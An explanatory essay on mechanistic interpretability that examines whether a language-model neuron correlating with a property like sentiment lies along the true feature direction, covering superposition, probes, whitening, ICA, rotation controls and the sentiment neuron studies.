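# When a neuron correlates with a property: whether the real structure lies along another direction in activation space

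## Neurons, directions and changes of basis

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks work, through their internal activity and weights. One of its oldest methods is to look for single neurons with a recognisable meaning. For example, a researcher might run a large set of product reviews through a language model, record one neuron's activity for each review, and compare it with ratings of how positive the reviews are. A correlation of 0.6 would not be enough to call it a sentiment neuron, because another direction in activation space might track sentiment more closely.

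A straight-line prediction from that neuron accounts for 0.6 squared, or 36%, of the variance in the ratings, so if the correlation is genuine, the layer carries at least some information about sentiment. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, grade claims about a network's internal features on six levels. This claim is at the lowest level, which requires only that some readout beat a guess made without the activations. Higher levels require accurate recovery of the property, identification of the direction that carries it, and a reconstruction that can replace the original activations without changing behaviour. The highest two require interventions that change behaviour through the claimed pathway, and an account that predicts cases it was not fitted to. The other 64% of the variance may be noise in the ratings, or it may be predictable from other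 neurons.

### Activations as points in a space

A layer of a network turns each input into a list of numbers, one per neuron. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in the layer's activation space, which has one axis for each neuron. A direction in that space gives each neuron a weight, and the reading along that direction is the sum of each neuron's activity times its weight. A single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and all the others are 0.

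The problem can occur in a layer with only two neurons. Suppose four reviews differ in sentiment and formality, with each property scored +1 or −1, and the layer represents sentiment along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and formality along (−0.8, 0.6). These directions are perpendicular, but neither lies along a neuron's axis.

| Review | Sentiment | Formality | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | 0.6 × neuron 1 + 0.8 × neuron 2 |
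|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal praise | +1 | +1 | −0.2 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Casual praise | +1 | −1 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Formal complaint | −1 | +1 | −1.4 | −0.2 | −1 |
| Casual complaint | −1 | −1 | 0.2 | −1.4 | −1 |

Neuron 1 correlates with sentiment at 0.6, but it correlates more strongly with formality, at −0.8, and is more active for the casual complaint than for the formal praise. The weighted sum in the last column recovers sentiment exactly. "Sentiment neuron" would therefore be a poor label for neuron 1, even though its correlation with sentiment is real.

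A rotation replaces the old axes with new ones that are also at right angles. Here a turn of about 53 degrees puts one axis along sentiment and the other along formality. The turn changes each review's coordinates but not the distances between reviews. Formal praise and casual complaint, for example, are 2.83 apart both before and after it. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* that the standard measures comparing networks by distances between activations therefore cannot detect the choice of axes.

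A search over both neurons would have picked neuron 2, which correlates at 0.8. In wider layers, even the best neuron's correlation can be lower. If three neurons share a sentiment direction equally, and the layer also stores two other independent properties at right angles to it, no single neuron correlates with sentiment above 0.58.

The example assumes the feature directions from the start, but nobody knows them in a trained network, and a correlation of 0.6 does not guarantee that a cleaner direction exists. Researchers can check whether the original axes are worth studying with a random-rotation control. They rotate the axes at random, repeat the neuron-level measurement, and see whether the real neurons do better than the arbitrary axes.

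### Three sets of coordinates in a transformer

How to interpret a neuron's correlation with a property depends largely on which part of the network the activations come from. A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, is a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward layer, or MLP, which processes each position separately. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish three easily confused quantities in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*.

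The MLP activations are the numbers inside the MLP, after a nonlinear function has acted on the units one by one. Each of these units is an MLP neuron. A matrix called the down-projection then mixes them into a vector of a different length, the MLP output. The block adds this vector to the residual stream, the running sum that every layer reads from and writes to. If *r* stands for the residual stream, *a* for the attention output and *m* for the MLP output, block *i* computes

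*r*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ₋₁ + *a*ᵢ + *m*ᵢ,

and the sum starts from the embedding, the vector that stands for the input token.

The MLP output is the most likely of the three to mislead, because it comes from the MLP but each of its coordinates blends many MLP neurons. Arora and colleagues measured how much this matters using circuits, which are small sets of units that preserve a behaviour when the researcher fixes all the other units at their average values. On subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, circuits built from MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than those built from MLP outputs. Earlier work had used the outputs as the neuron baseline, which made neurons look far less useful than they were.

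Papers use the word "neuron" differently, so two papers can seem to disagree about neurons when they have measured different things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) typically reserves the word for axes that the architecture makes special, which include MLP neurons but not residual-stream coordinates. De Varda and colleagues apply it to the residual stream too.

### Privileged bases

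Without a nonlinear function, a layer has no special axes. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment in which they multiply a word embedding by an invertible matrix M and the weights that follow by the inverse of M. The model behaves exactly as before but has different axes, so its behaviour gives no reason to favour the old axes over the new.

A ReLU is a common nonlinear function that replaces negative numbers with zero. In the two-neuron example, it changes the activations for formal praise from (−0.2, 1.4) to (0, 1.4). In the rotated coordinates the same review is (1, 1), which ReLU does not change. Applying ReLU and then rotating therefore gives a different result from rotating and then applying ReLU, so the axes on which the function acts are no longer interchangeable with others. A basis that the architecture or training singles out in this or a similar way is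 called a privileged basis.

Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares neurons to bytes of computer memory. A processor has operations that act on whole bytes, which encourages programs to keep related information together in a byte. Similarly, activation functions act on single neurons, which encourages features to line up with neurons. Elhage and colleagues stress that a basis privileged in this way does not guarantee alignment, but they treat having one as the minimum condition for asking whether a neuron is interpretable.

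No function of this kind acts on the coordinates of the residual stream, and researchers disagree about whether those coordinates are special anyway. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) reports privileged axes in the MLP and attention branches of transformers but not in the residual stream. De Varda and colleagues find a modest preference for the original axes in the residual stream as well.

They also distinguish two claims that people tend to conflate when they call axes "privileged". One is that the axes are convergent, meaning that similar response patterns appear along single axes in separately trained networks. The other is that the axes match properties people can name, such as sentiment. Neither claim implies the other, since separately trained networks could share axes that nobody can interpret.

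### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A feature here means a property of the input that the network represents and that its later computation can use. Others count any function of the input as a feature, but Olah objects that a detector for "car and cat" would then qualify as readily as a detector for cars. He prefers to define features as the independent units into which a representation decomposes, even if people have no word for them. This matters for the sentiment neuron because "sentiment" is the researcher's category, and the network may instead represent several narrower properties, such as disappointment and sarcasm, that a sentiment rating combines.

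A monosemantic neuron responds to exactly one feature, while a polysemantic neuron responds to several that seem unrelated. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) show a polysemantic neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that seems to respond to dog noses and to metal poles. Another, in the language model GPT2-Medium, responds to commas in lists, to adjectives such as "small" and "tired", and to some prepositions.

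Superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, may explain such neurons. A space of *n* dimensions has only *n* directions at right angles to one another, so some feature directions must overlap, and a reading along one picks up a little of the others. This interference is less of a problem when features are sparse (absent from most inputs), because two overlapping features then seldom occur together.

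Elhage and colleagues produced the effect in small ReLU networks trained to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were present on most inputs, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

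Polysemanticity and superposition are different, though researchers often treat them as the same thing. Polysemanticity is an observation about neurons, while superposition is a claim about how many features there are and how their directions lie. Both neurons in the table above are polysemantic, since each responds to sentiment and to formality, yet the layer has two dimensions and its two feature directions don't overlap. Shi and colleagues give the example of a 45-degree rotation, after which each of two neurons responds equally to both features while the feature directions stay at right angles. They therefore define superposition in terms of feature directions, requiring that some of them overlap and that a single decoder can still recover every feature to a stated accuracy. Elhage and colleagues also allow that a code can be free of superposition even when every neuron takes part in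 representing every input.

*Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) describes trained networks whose neurons were polysemantic even though there were fewer features than neurons. Neurons can also mix features because the computation uses the mixtures. For example, a layer can multiply *x* by *y* with the identity 4*xy* = (*x* + *y*)² − (*x* − *y*)², using some units that respond to the sum and some that respond to the difference. If *x* and *y* are taken as the features, every one of these units is polysemantic.

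So a polysemantic neuron is not, by itself, evidence of superposition, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also cautions. If the features lie on a rotated set of perpendicular axes, the right rotation gives each feature its own axis and loses no information. No rotation can do this for a layer in superposition, because a rotation yields only as many axes as there are dimensions, and the layer has more features than that. For example, five features arranged as a pentagon in two dimensions have only two axes available.

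### Two ways to look for a direction

To train a linear probe, the researcher collects activations labelled with the property of interest and fits one weight per neuron, plus a constant, so that the weighted sum predicts the label. Given enough reviews, a probe on the two-neuron layer would return the direction (0.6, 0.8). A sparse probe is limited to a handful of neurons. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) applies sparse probes to MLP activations on the grounds that features should line up with axes there, while there is no comparable reason to expect this in the residual stream.

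A good probe score shows that a property can be read from the layer, but not that the network reads it. A bad score can also mislead, because the layer may store the property in a form that a linear probe can't fully recover. Shi and colleagues work through a case in which one dimension stores two features as a difference, *h* = *f*₁ − *f*₂, where each feature is independently present with probability *p*. The best linear readout captures only half of each feature's variance, however small *p* is, so a linear probe would get a mediocre score even though both features are stored. A readout with a ReLU treats positive values of *h* as the first feature and negative values as the second, and fails only when both are present. It captures 1 − *p*/(1 − *p*) of the variance, or about 99% when each feature appears on 1% of inputs.

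A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second, smaller model that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active directions out of a large learned set. For an activation vector **x**, it computes

**f** = *g*(W(**x** − **b**₁) + **b**₂),

where W is a learned matrix, **b**₁ and **b**₂ are learned offsets and *g* is a nonlinear function such as ReLU. Most entries of **f** are zero on any given input, and each nonzero entry contributes its own direction to the reconstruction. The set can hold many more directions than the layer has dimensions (eight times as many in the SAEs that Arora and colleagues used), so an SAE can look for features in superposition, which a rotation cannot do. Finding interpretable directions this way does not prove superposition, however, since the method can recover them from a layer that has none. And the researcher still has to work out what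 each direction means.

### Readings of the correlation

With these terms in hand, at least five accounts of the 0.6 are possible, and they predict different things.

- The neuron is the feature, and the gap between 0.6 and 1 comes from noisy ratings or from a mismatch between the researcher's idea of sentiment and the network's. No other direction should then do much better on new texts, and a random rotation should make the best single axis worse.
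- The neuron lies near a feature direction that a rotation would expose, as in the table. A weighted combination of neurons should then predict sentiment clearly better than the neuron does, and the same rotation should tidy up other features too.
- The layer holds more features than dimensions. A better direction for sentiment may well exist, but no single rotation can give every feature its own axis, and even the best direction picks up interference.
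- The structure is not a direction at all. De Varda and colleagues cite work that found the days of the week arranged on a circle, where any one axis tracks the day only in part. Black and colleagues make a broader objection. ReLU networks cut activation space into regions, each with its own linear map, so the meaning of a direction can change from one region to the next. When they scaled up the activations for a picture of a cougar, leaving their direction alone, the network classified the picture as a cheetah.
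- The correlation comes from selection or a confound. Among 10,000 neurons unrelated to sentiment, a few would be expected to pass 0.6 in one direction or the other by luck if the researcher used only 30 reviews. Scoring the chosen neuron on new reviews exposes that error. It does not expose a confound, such as a neuron that tracks exclamation marks in a collection where happy customers use more of them. An untrained network makes a useful comparison here: according to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), probes and sparse autoencoders can produce plausible-looking explanations even of networks with random weights.

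Several of these can be true at once. For example, a neuron may lie close to a sentiment direction in a layer that also stores features in superposition, and its score may be inflated because someone picked it out of thousands.

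## What a correlation with one neuron implies mathematically

A neuron that correlates with sentiment at 0.6 may or may not lie near the sentiment direction, depending on how the layer's neurons vary together. The covariance matrix describes this shared variation. It has a row and a column for each neuron, with each neuron's variance on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair elsewhere.

### From covariances to a correlation

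Let **h** be the list of a layer's activations on one input, *h*ᵢ the activation of neuron *i*, and C the covariance matrix over a large set of inputs. Suppose for now that the property is exactly linear, so that it equals a weighted sum *z* = **w**·**h**. Covariances add up, so neuron *i*'s covariance with *z* is the sum of its covariances with all the neurons (itself included), each multiplied by that neuron's weight:

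cov(*h*ᵢ, *z*) = Σⱼ Cᵢⱼ*w*ⱼ = (C**w**)ᵢ.

By the same reasoning, the variance of *z* is **w**ᵀC**w**. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation:

corr(*h*ᵢ, *z*) = (C**w**)ᵢ / √(Cᵢᵢ × **w**ᵀC**w**).

Neuron *i*'s own weight is only one term in the numerator. A neuron with zero weight can therefore correlate with the property because it covaries with neurons that have weight, and a neuron with a large weight can have zero correlation. Suppose neuron 1 responds to sentiment plus review length and neuron 2 responds to length alone, where sentiment and length are independent and have equal variance. Subtracting neuron 2 from neuron 1 recovers sentiment exactly, so the weights are 1 and −1, but neuron 1's correlation with sentiment is 0.71 and neuron 2's is 0.

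Neuroscientists have the same problem when they decode brain recordings. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* notes that a decoder can give weight to a source with no relevant signal because that source cancels correlated noise. The usual remedy is a formula from Haufe and colleagues, which *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* also uses. The formula multiplies the decoder's weights by the covariance matrix of the recordings and divides by the variance of the decoded signal. In the notation above, this is C**w** / var(*z*), which differs from the list of correlations only in scaling.

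A probe's weights specify how to combine the neurons to read the property, while a neuron's correlation measures how closely that neuron alone follows it. In the example, a researcher who ranks neurons by correlation would discard neuron 2, and the best readout's correlation with sentiment would fall from 1 to 0.71.

### When the correlation is a cosine

The formula becomes much simpler when the activations are white, meaning that the neurons are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. C is then the identity matrix, and

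corr(*h*ᵢ, *z*) = *w*ᵢ / ‖**w**‖ = cos θᵢ,

where ‖**w**‖ is the length of **w** and θᵢ is the angle between the neuron's axis and **w**. A correlation of 0.6 corresponds to 53 degrees. Even 0.9 leaves an angle of 26 degrees.

The squared cosines between a direction and a full set of perpendicular axes add up to 1, by Pythagoras' theorem. If one neuron correlates with *z* at 0.6, the other neurons therefore account for 64% of the variance in *z*.

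Real ratings are rarely an exact weighted sum of activations. Let *y* be the rating, *z* the prediction of *y* from the best linear probe, and R the correlation between them, so that R² is the share of the variance in *y* that the probe explains. What the probe misses is uncorrelated with every neuron, which means that

corr(*h*ᵢ, *y*) = R × corr(*h*ᵢ, *z*).

For white activations, the squared correlations with *y* then add up to R² instead of 1, so the angle implied by a neuron's correlation of 0.6 depends on how well the best probe predicts the ratings. If the probe's correlation with the ratings is 1, the neuron is 53 degrees from the probe's direction. If the probe reaches only 0.7, the cosine is 0.6/0.7, or 0.86, and the angle is 31 degrees. If the probe reaches only 0.6, the neuron lies exactly along the probe's direction, and no weighted sum of the layer's neurons can predict any of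 the remaining 64% of the variance. Telling these cases apart requires the probe's correlation as well as the neuron's.

When neurons are correlated with one another, their squared correlations with the property no longer add up to R². Take two neurons that each correlate with the ratings at 0.6. If they are uncorrelated, a probe on both explains 72% of the variance. If they correlate with each other at 0.8, they mostly repeat the same information, and the probe explains 40%. If they correlate at −0.28, it explains all of it, because the errors cancel. In general, with **r** for the list of neuron-property correlations and P for the matrix of correlations between neurons,

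R² = **r**ᵀP⁻¹**r**.

If the neurons are decorrelated first, their squared correlations with the property add up to R². *High-dimensional regression and variable selection using CAR scores* (2010) shows this for predictors in a regression. But each decorrelated predictor is a mixture of the originals, so its squared correlation can't be attributed to a single neuron. There are also infinitely many ways to whiten the same data. *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation* (Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer, 2015) compares five common ones and identifies the one that keeps each new variable as correlated as possible, on average, with the original it replaces. That version is the natural choice for interpreting the results in terms of neurons.

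Correlation is also an unreliable guide to angle when neurons have unequal variances. Suppose two uncorrelated neurons have variances of 9 and 1, and the property is their sum. The direction (1, 1) lies 45 degrees from both axes, but the property correlates at 0.95 with the first neuron and 0.32 with the second, because the first contributes nine times as much variance.

*Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) treats each neuron as a list of its responses to a set of inputs. Once every list has a mean of zero and a length of 1, the inner product of two lists is both their correlation and the cosine of the angle between them. This angle equals the angle between two directions in activation space only when all the neurons are uncorrelated and have the same variance, which includes the case of white activations.

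### Three worked examples

Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two independent features, *f*₁ and *f*₂, each with a variance of 1, along directions 30 degrees away from the neurons' axes:

*h*₁ = 0.87*f*₁ − 0.50*f*₂
*h*₂ = 0.50*f*₁ + 0.87*f*₂

Neuron 1 correlates with *f*₁ at 0.87, and neuron 2 at 0.50. The squares, 0.75 and 0.25, add up to 1, so the layer contains *f*₁ in full. Rotating the axes back by 30 degrees gives one axis that correlates with *f*₁ at 1 and another at 0. Someone who tested only neuron 1 would find a very high correlation with *f*₁ and could easily decide not to test other directions, even though a quarter of the neuron's variance comes from an unrelated feature.

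Rotation helps less if the layer has to hold a third feature. Suppose three independent features with unit variance point in directions 120 degrees apart in two dimensions. Projecting the activations onto the first feature's direction gives that feature minus half of each of the other two. The projection's variance is 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5, so its correlation with the first feature is 1/√1.5 = 0.82. Every other direction gives a lower correlation. A neuron exactly aligned with the first feature's direction would therefore have a correlation of only 0.82, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that a cleaner direction exists nearby.

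The extra 0.5 in that variance is interference from the other features. Elhage and colleagues compute the same quantity in their toy models by projecting every other feature onto a given feature's direction and summing the squares. For features with equal variance and unit-length directions, the correlation between a feature and the reading along its direction is at most 1/√(1 + *I*), where *I* is the interference. At *I* = 1, the other features together contribute as much variance to the reading as the feature itself, and the limit is 0.71.

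In larger layers, if *n* independent features of equal variance share *m* dimensions, the R² of the best linear readout, averaged over the features, is *m*/*n* for any arrangement of directions that spans the space. Three features in two dimensions give 2/3, which is 0.82 squared. Two features in one dimension give 1/2, the value Shi and colleagues reported for that case.

The rule limits only linear readouts. In the example with three directions, suppose the features are never negative and only one is active at a time. A reading along the first feature's direction is positive when that feature is active and negative when either of the others is, so a ReLU removes the interference completely. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) use compressed sensing to make the general point in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*. If at most *k* of *n* features are active at once,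 a number of neurons proportional to *k* ln(*n*/*k*) can be enough to recover all the features exactly, provided their directions overlap little enough. With 10 active features out of 10,000, *k* ln(*n*/*k*) is about 69, so 500 neurons would be enough even if the constant of proportionality were as high as seven. A linear probe on those 500 neurons would explain 5% of a feature's variance on average, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22. So even when the best direction correlates only weakly with a feature, the layer may still hold enough information to recover it exactly.

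Rotating the axes can make them uncorrelated, but the new axes may not mean anything. For example, if two neurons each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.8, a 45-degree rotation gives two uncorrelated axes, (*h*₁ + *h*₂)/√2 with a variance of 1.8 and (*h*₁ − *h*₂)/√2 with a variance of 0.2. Principal component analysis (PCA) does the same thing in general, finding perpendicular directions along which the data are uncorrelated and ordering them by variance.

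But many different situations produce these same four numbers. The network may represent overall sentiment along the sum and something subtler along the difference. Or neuron 1 may respond to praise and neuron 2 to exclamation marks, which usually occur together in reviews. In that case the original neurons are the meaningful units, and the rotation has replaced two clean features with two mixtures. The sum axis would still look convincing to anyone who tested it against either praise or exclamation marks, because it correlates at 0.95 with both neurons.

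### What arbitrary axes score by chance

A researcher usually finds a sentiment neuron by scoring every neuron in a layer and keeping the best. The right baseline for its score is therefore the best score among many arbitrary axes, which can be much higher than a typical axis's score.

If a layer has 4,096 neurons with white activations, and a linear property's direction is unrelated to the neurons' axes, then each neuron's correlation with the property is one coordinate of a random unit vector. These coordinates have a standard deviation of 1/√4,096, or about 0.016. The largest in absolute value is typically about 3.8 standard deviations from zero, so the best neuron correlates at about 0.06.

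The result is very different if the variance is concentrated in a few dimensions. Suppose the layer still has 4,096 neurons, but its activations vary in only ten dimensions, with equal variance in each, and each neuron's activation is a random combination of those ten. Two random directions in ten dimensions are often fairly close together, so among 4,096 neurons, one is likely to have a direction very close to the property's. The same calculation gives the following results for other numbers of dimensions.

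| Dimensions sharing the variance equally | Typical correlation of one neuron | Best of 4,096 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.016 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.90 |

A correlation of 0.6 would be very surprising in the top row. In the bottom row, about 5% of the neurons (roughly 200 of the 4,096) would exceed it, even though none of them has any special connection with the property.

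A single dominant direction can have the same effect in a layer that otherwise uses all its dimensions. Suppose sentiment lies along a direction that carries 36% of the layer's total variance, and the rest is spread thinly over thousands of other directions. About a third of randomly chosen axes would then correlate with sentiment at 0.6 or more in absolute value, because nearly every axis overlaps slightly with the sentiment direction. Finding a neuron at 0.6 would be evidence that sentiment accounts for much of the layer's variance, but it would reveal almost nothing about that particular neuron.

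A neuron can also score well by chance because the number of reviews is limited. Over *N* reviews, the correlation between two unrelated variables behaves like the cosine between random directions in *N* − 1 dimensions, at least if the activations are roughly Gaussian (bell-shaped). The table therefore also gives the best score among 4,096 independent neurons unrelated to sentiment, which is about 0.37 with 101 reviews and about 0.90 with 11.

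These two kinds of luck need different checks. Testing on reviews held out from the search exposes a correlation that came from a small sample, but not one that came from concentrated variance. The latter correlation is real and will appear again in any new set of reviews, even though it has no connection with the neuron basis in particular.

A random-rotation control tests for that connection. The researcher repeats it with new rotations to see how much the score of the best rotated axis varies. For a fair comparison, the rotated axes must go through the same selection as the neurons, with one set of reviews to choose the best axis and another to score it. Rotation does not change the score of the best linear probe, because the probe's weights can rotate along with the activations. Any gap between the neurons and the rotated axes therefore comes from the choice of axes.

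A few neurons with enormous variance can distort the comparison if they are irrelevant to the property. Every rotated axis will include a large contribution from them, and the original neurons will correlate more strongly with the property for that reason alone. Scaling each neuron to the same variance before rotating avoids this. Hyvärinen (2013), in *Independent component analysis*, describes a related baseline for judging whether components found in two different datasets match. It whitens the data and then treats the rotation as completely random.

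The number of neurons also has to be the same on both sides of the comparison, because otherwise a best-match score can mislead. In one example from Khosla and Williams, two three-neuron networks have nothing in common, yet each gets a perfect score against a six-neuron network that contains a match for every neuron in both. A wide layer has the same advantage in a search for a sentiment neuron, since it has more candidates.

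Passing the control can show that the neuron basis is better than arbitrary, but finding out whether this neuron is the best place to read sentiment requires comparing it with other directions. If the best neuron in the white 4,096-neuron layer correlates with sentiment at 0.6 and the best rotated axis reaches only 0.06, chance is not a plausible explanation for the neuron's alignment with sentiment. But the neuron is still 53 degrees from the sentiment direction, and the other neurons account for 64% of the variance along that direction.

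### What can single out one rotation

The neurons' axes may be the wrong ones, and the covariance matrix of the activations is not enough to find the right ones. In the earlier table of four reviews, neurons 1 and 2 are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. The same is true of sentiment and formality, and of the two axes given by any other rotation, so the covariance matrix can't distinguish the sentiment direction from any other.

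Kessy and colleagues state the general result that every matrix that whitens the data has the form QC^(−1/2), where C is the data's covariance matrix and Q can be any orthogonal matrix. Whitening therefore doesn't determine the rotation, and covariance can identify features only with further assumptions. For instance, PCA will find features that are uncorrelated, lie in perpendicular directions and have different variances, but it can't identify them if their variances are equal.

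The missing information can come from statistical independence, a stronger condition than a lack of correlation. Two variables are independent if knowing one doesn't help predict the other. The two neurons are uncorrelated across the four reviews but far from independent, because neuron 2 must be 1.4 whenever neuron 1 is −0.2. Sentiment and formality are independent, since knowing that a review is positive doesn't help predict how formal it is. The only rotation that gives independent coordinates is the one that aligns the axes with sentiment and formality, apart from swapping the two axes or reversing their signs.

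*Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* (Comon, 1994) turned this into a general method. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for the linear transformation that makes the components as independent as possible. Comon presented it as an extension of PCA, which can impose independence only up to second order (that is, at the level of covariances). The tutorial *Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen and Oja, 2000) uses the standard example of two people talking in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a different mixture of the voices, and ICA can recover the separate voices without being given the speakers' positions.

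Gaussian variables are the exception. The joint density of two independent Gaussian variables with variances of 1 is

*p*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(*x*₁² + *x*₂²)/2),

which depends only on the distance from the origin. The cloud of points is perfectly round and looks the same after any rotation. Two sources with this distribution could lie along any pair of perpendicular axes, and no amount of data would show which. As Hyvärinen and Oja note, the method still works if only one of the sources is Gaussian.

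Psychologists argued about this problem decades earlier. Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, recount how Louis Thurstone and Henry Kaiser rotated the factors behind data such as exam answers until they were easier to interpret, for example as linguistic and mathematical ability. Critics objected that the choice of rotation was arbitrary, and in 1956 Anderson and Rubin proved that all rotations fit equally well if the factors are Gaussian. Textbooks kept repeating the proof but still recommended rotation because it worked in practice. Rohe and Zeng explain this with Maxwell's theorem. Among distributions of independent variables, only the Gaussian stays the same under every rotation, so the objection doesn't apply to independent factors that aren't Gaussian.

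Excess kurtosis is a common measure of that shape. For a variable with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, it is the average of the fourth power minus 3, so it is 0 for a Gaussian. Sentiment in the four reviews is always +1 or −1, so its excess kurtosis is 1 − 3 = −2. Neuron 1 mixes sentiment with formality, and its excess kurtosis is −1.08. Mixing independent variables generally makes the result more Gaussian, for the same reason that the sum of many dice approaches a bell curve. An axis with unusually non-Gaussian readings is therefore a good candidate for an unmixed source.

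Sparse features are strongly non-Gaussian. Rohe and Zeng prove that any variable that is zero more than five-sixths of the time has positive excess kurtosis. A feature that is present on 1% of inputs, always at the same strength, has an excess kurtosis of 95, and an equal mixture of two such features has 47.5. Rohe and Zeng also analysed which words appear in each of 300,000 New York Times articles. Plots of the principal components showed streaks radiating from the centre at various angles. A rotation lined the streaks up with the axes, as expected if each article drew on only a few topics. This is encouraging for language models, whose features are also thought to be absent from most inputs.

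The amount of data needed to recover the rotation depends on how far the sources are from Gaussian. *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* (2022) derives a sufficient sample size. As excess kurtosis approaches zero, this sample size eventually grows with the inverse square of the excess kurtosis, so halving the excess kurtosis quadruples the sample size. The discussion leaves open whether a smaller sample would be enough.

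According to Hyvärinen, ICA's guarantee requires independent sources, non-Gaussian sources, and as many observed variables as sources. Neural networks may well violate independence, since praise and exclamation marks aren't independent in real reviews, and neither are most properties of text. Hyvärinen reports that ICA tolerates some dependence in practice. *Beyond independent component analysis* (2025) studies a weaker condition than independence, under which knowing one source does not change the expected value of another. Under this condition, non-Gaussian sources alone don't guarantee a unique answer, and the sources must also meet conditions on their higher-order statistics.

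Superposition violates the third condition, so an ICA that returns one component per dimension can't return every feature. Methods that look for more directions than dimensions need another assumption, such as sparsity, in place of that condition.

Even a rotation that the data determine may not be meaningful. Suppose the inputs to a set of MLP neurons are independent Gaussian noise, which has no preferred axes. After a ReLU, each neuron is zero half the time and has an excess kurtosis of about 2.4. ICA could then identify the neuron basis because of the ReLU, even though the neurons represent only noise. High kurtosis in an MLP neuron is therefore weak evidence for a feature unless it exceeds what the activation function alone would produce.

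Given sentiment ratings for enough reviews, the best linear probe is unique as long as no neuron is an exact weighted sum of the others, so labels can pick out one direction even in Gaussian data. They don't determine how to rotate the remaining dimensions, and the direction will track exclamation marks if the ratings do.

When candidates fit the recorded activations equally well, a researcher can still distinguish them by changing the activations, because the candidates imply different effects. In the two-neuron layer, raising neuron 1 by one unit raises sentiment by 0.6 and lowers formality by 0.8. Moving the activations one unit along (0.6, 0.8) raises sentiment by 1 and does not change formality. If later layers use these two properties, the two changes should affect the network's output differently.

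## Studies that read a property from a single neuron

The simplest way to label a neuron is to run a large collection of text through the network, sort the texts by the neuron's activation, and look for a pattern in the top ten or twenty. A researcher with labelled data can instead score every neuron by its correlation with the label, or by the difference in its average activation between examples with and without the property. Another option is to train a linear probe on the whole layer and pick the neurons with the largest weights.

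These methods can disagree about the same layer. The neuron in the earlier example, which responded only to review length, had a large weight in the best readout of sentiment but no correlation with sentiment. Top examples come from the extreme end of a neuron's range, so they don't show how it behaves on other inputs. The survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021) describes a neuron that seemed to stand for horse racing until researchers generated new contexts for it and found that it responded to racing in general.

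### The sentiment neuron

The best-known neuron label, "sentiment", comes from *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017). They trained a recurrent network, which reads text one step at a time and carries a memory forward, to predict the next byte in 82 million Amazon reviews. The network's 4,096 memory cells are different from MLP neurons and residual-stream coordinates, but its gates act on the cells one by one, which Radford and colleagues suggest may encourage features to line up with single cells.

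The training data had no sentiment labels. To find out what the network had learned, OpenAI's researchers ran labelled reviews through it, recorded the cell values after the last byte, and fitted a logistic regression, a linear probe for yes-or-no labels. They added an L1 penalty, which pushes unhelpful weights to zero. *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) reports that the probe used surprisingly few cells and that one cell was highly predictive on its own. On film reviews from IMDB, a threshold on that cell classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a probe on all 4,096 cells.

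An accuracy of 92.3% from a single cell is a much stronger result than a correlation of 0.6. If positive and negative reviews are equally common and the errors are split evenly between them, 92.3% accuracy means a correlation of 0.85 between the thresholded cell and the label, while a correlation of 0.6 means only 80% accuracy. Radford and colleagues concluded that the cell's value contained almost all the sentiment information the model had kept.

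In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) tested that conclusion using the released weights. They trained classifiers on all the cells, on the sentiment cell alone, and on every cell except that one. The table gives the percentage of test reviews each classifier got right.

| Dataset | All cells | Sentiment cell alone | All but the sentiment cell |
|---|---|---|---|
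| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 91.76 | 88.52 | 91.87 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 87.52 | 84.52 | 86.96 |
| Amazon customer reviews | 91.38 | 88.33 | 90.72 |
| IMDB | 92.28 | 91.46 | 91.77 |

The cell performs well alone, but removing it lowers performance by at most 0.66 percentage points and slightly improves it on one dataset. The other cells must therefore carry much of the same information, even though Radford and colleagues were right that one cell was nearly sufficient on IMDB.

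Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on random groups of 100 cells, and most of them beat the sentiment cell. Only about 2% of random groups include that cell, so its inclusion can't explain the result. But each classifier used 100 cells, so the result doesn't show that another single axis would do better than the sentiment cell. Neither study rotated the activation space, so we don't know how well the best of 4,096 arbitrary axes would have scored.

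The deletion also applied only to the classifier's input. The network kept the cell, so the experiment shows what the classifier can do without it, not what the network can do. Radford and colleagues did change the network's state by holding the cell at 1 or −1 while the model wrote reviews. The reviews became mostly positive or negative to match, although some negative reviews still contained positive sentences. The cell therefore influences the output, but shifting a group of other cells might have a similar effect.

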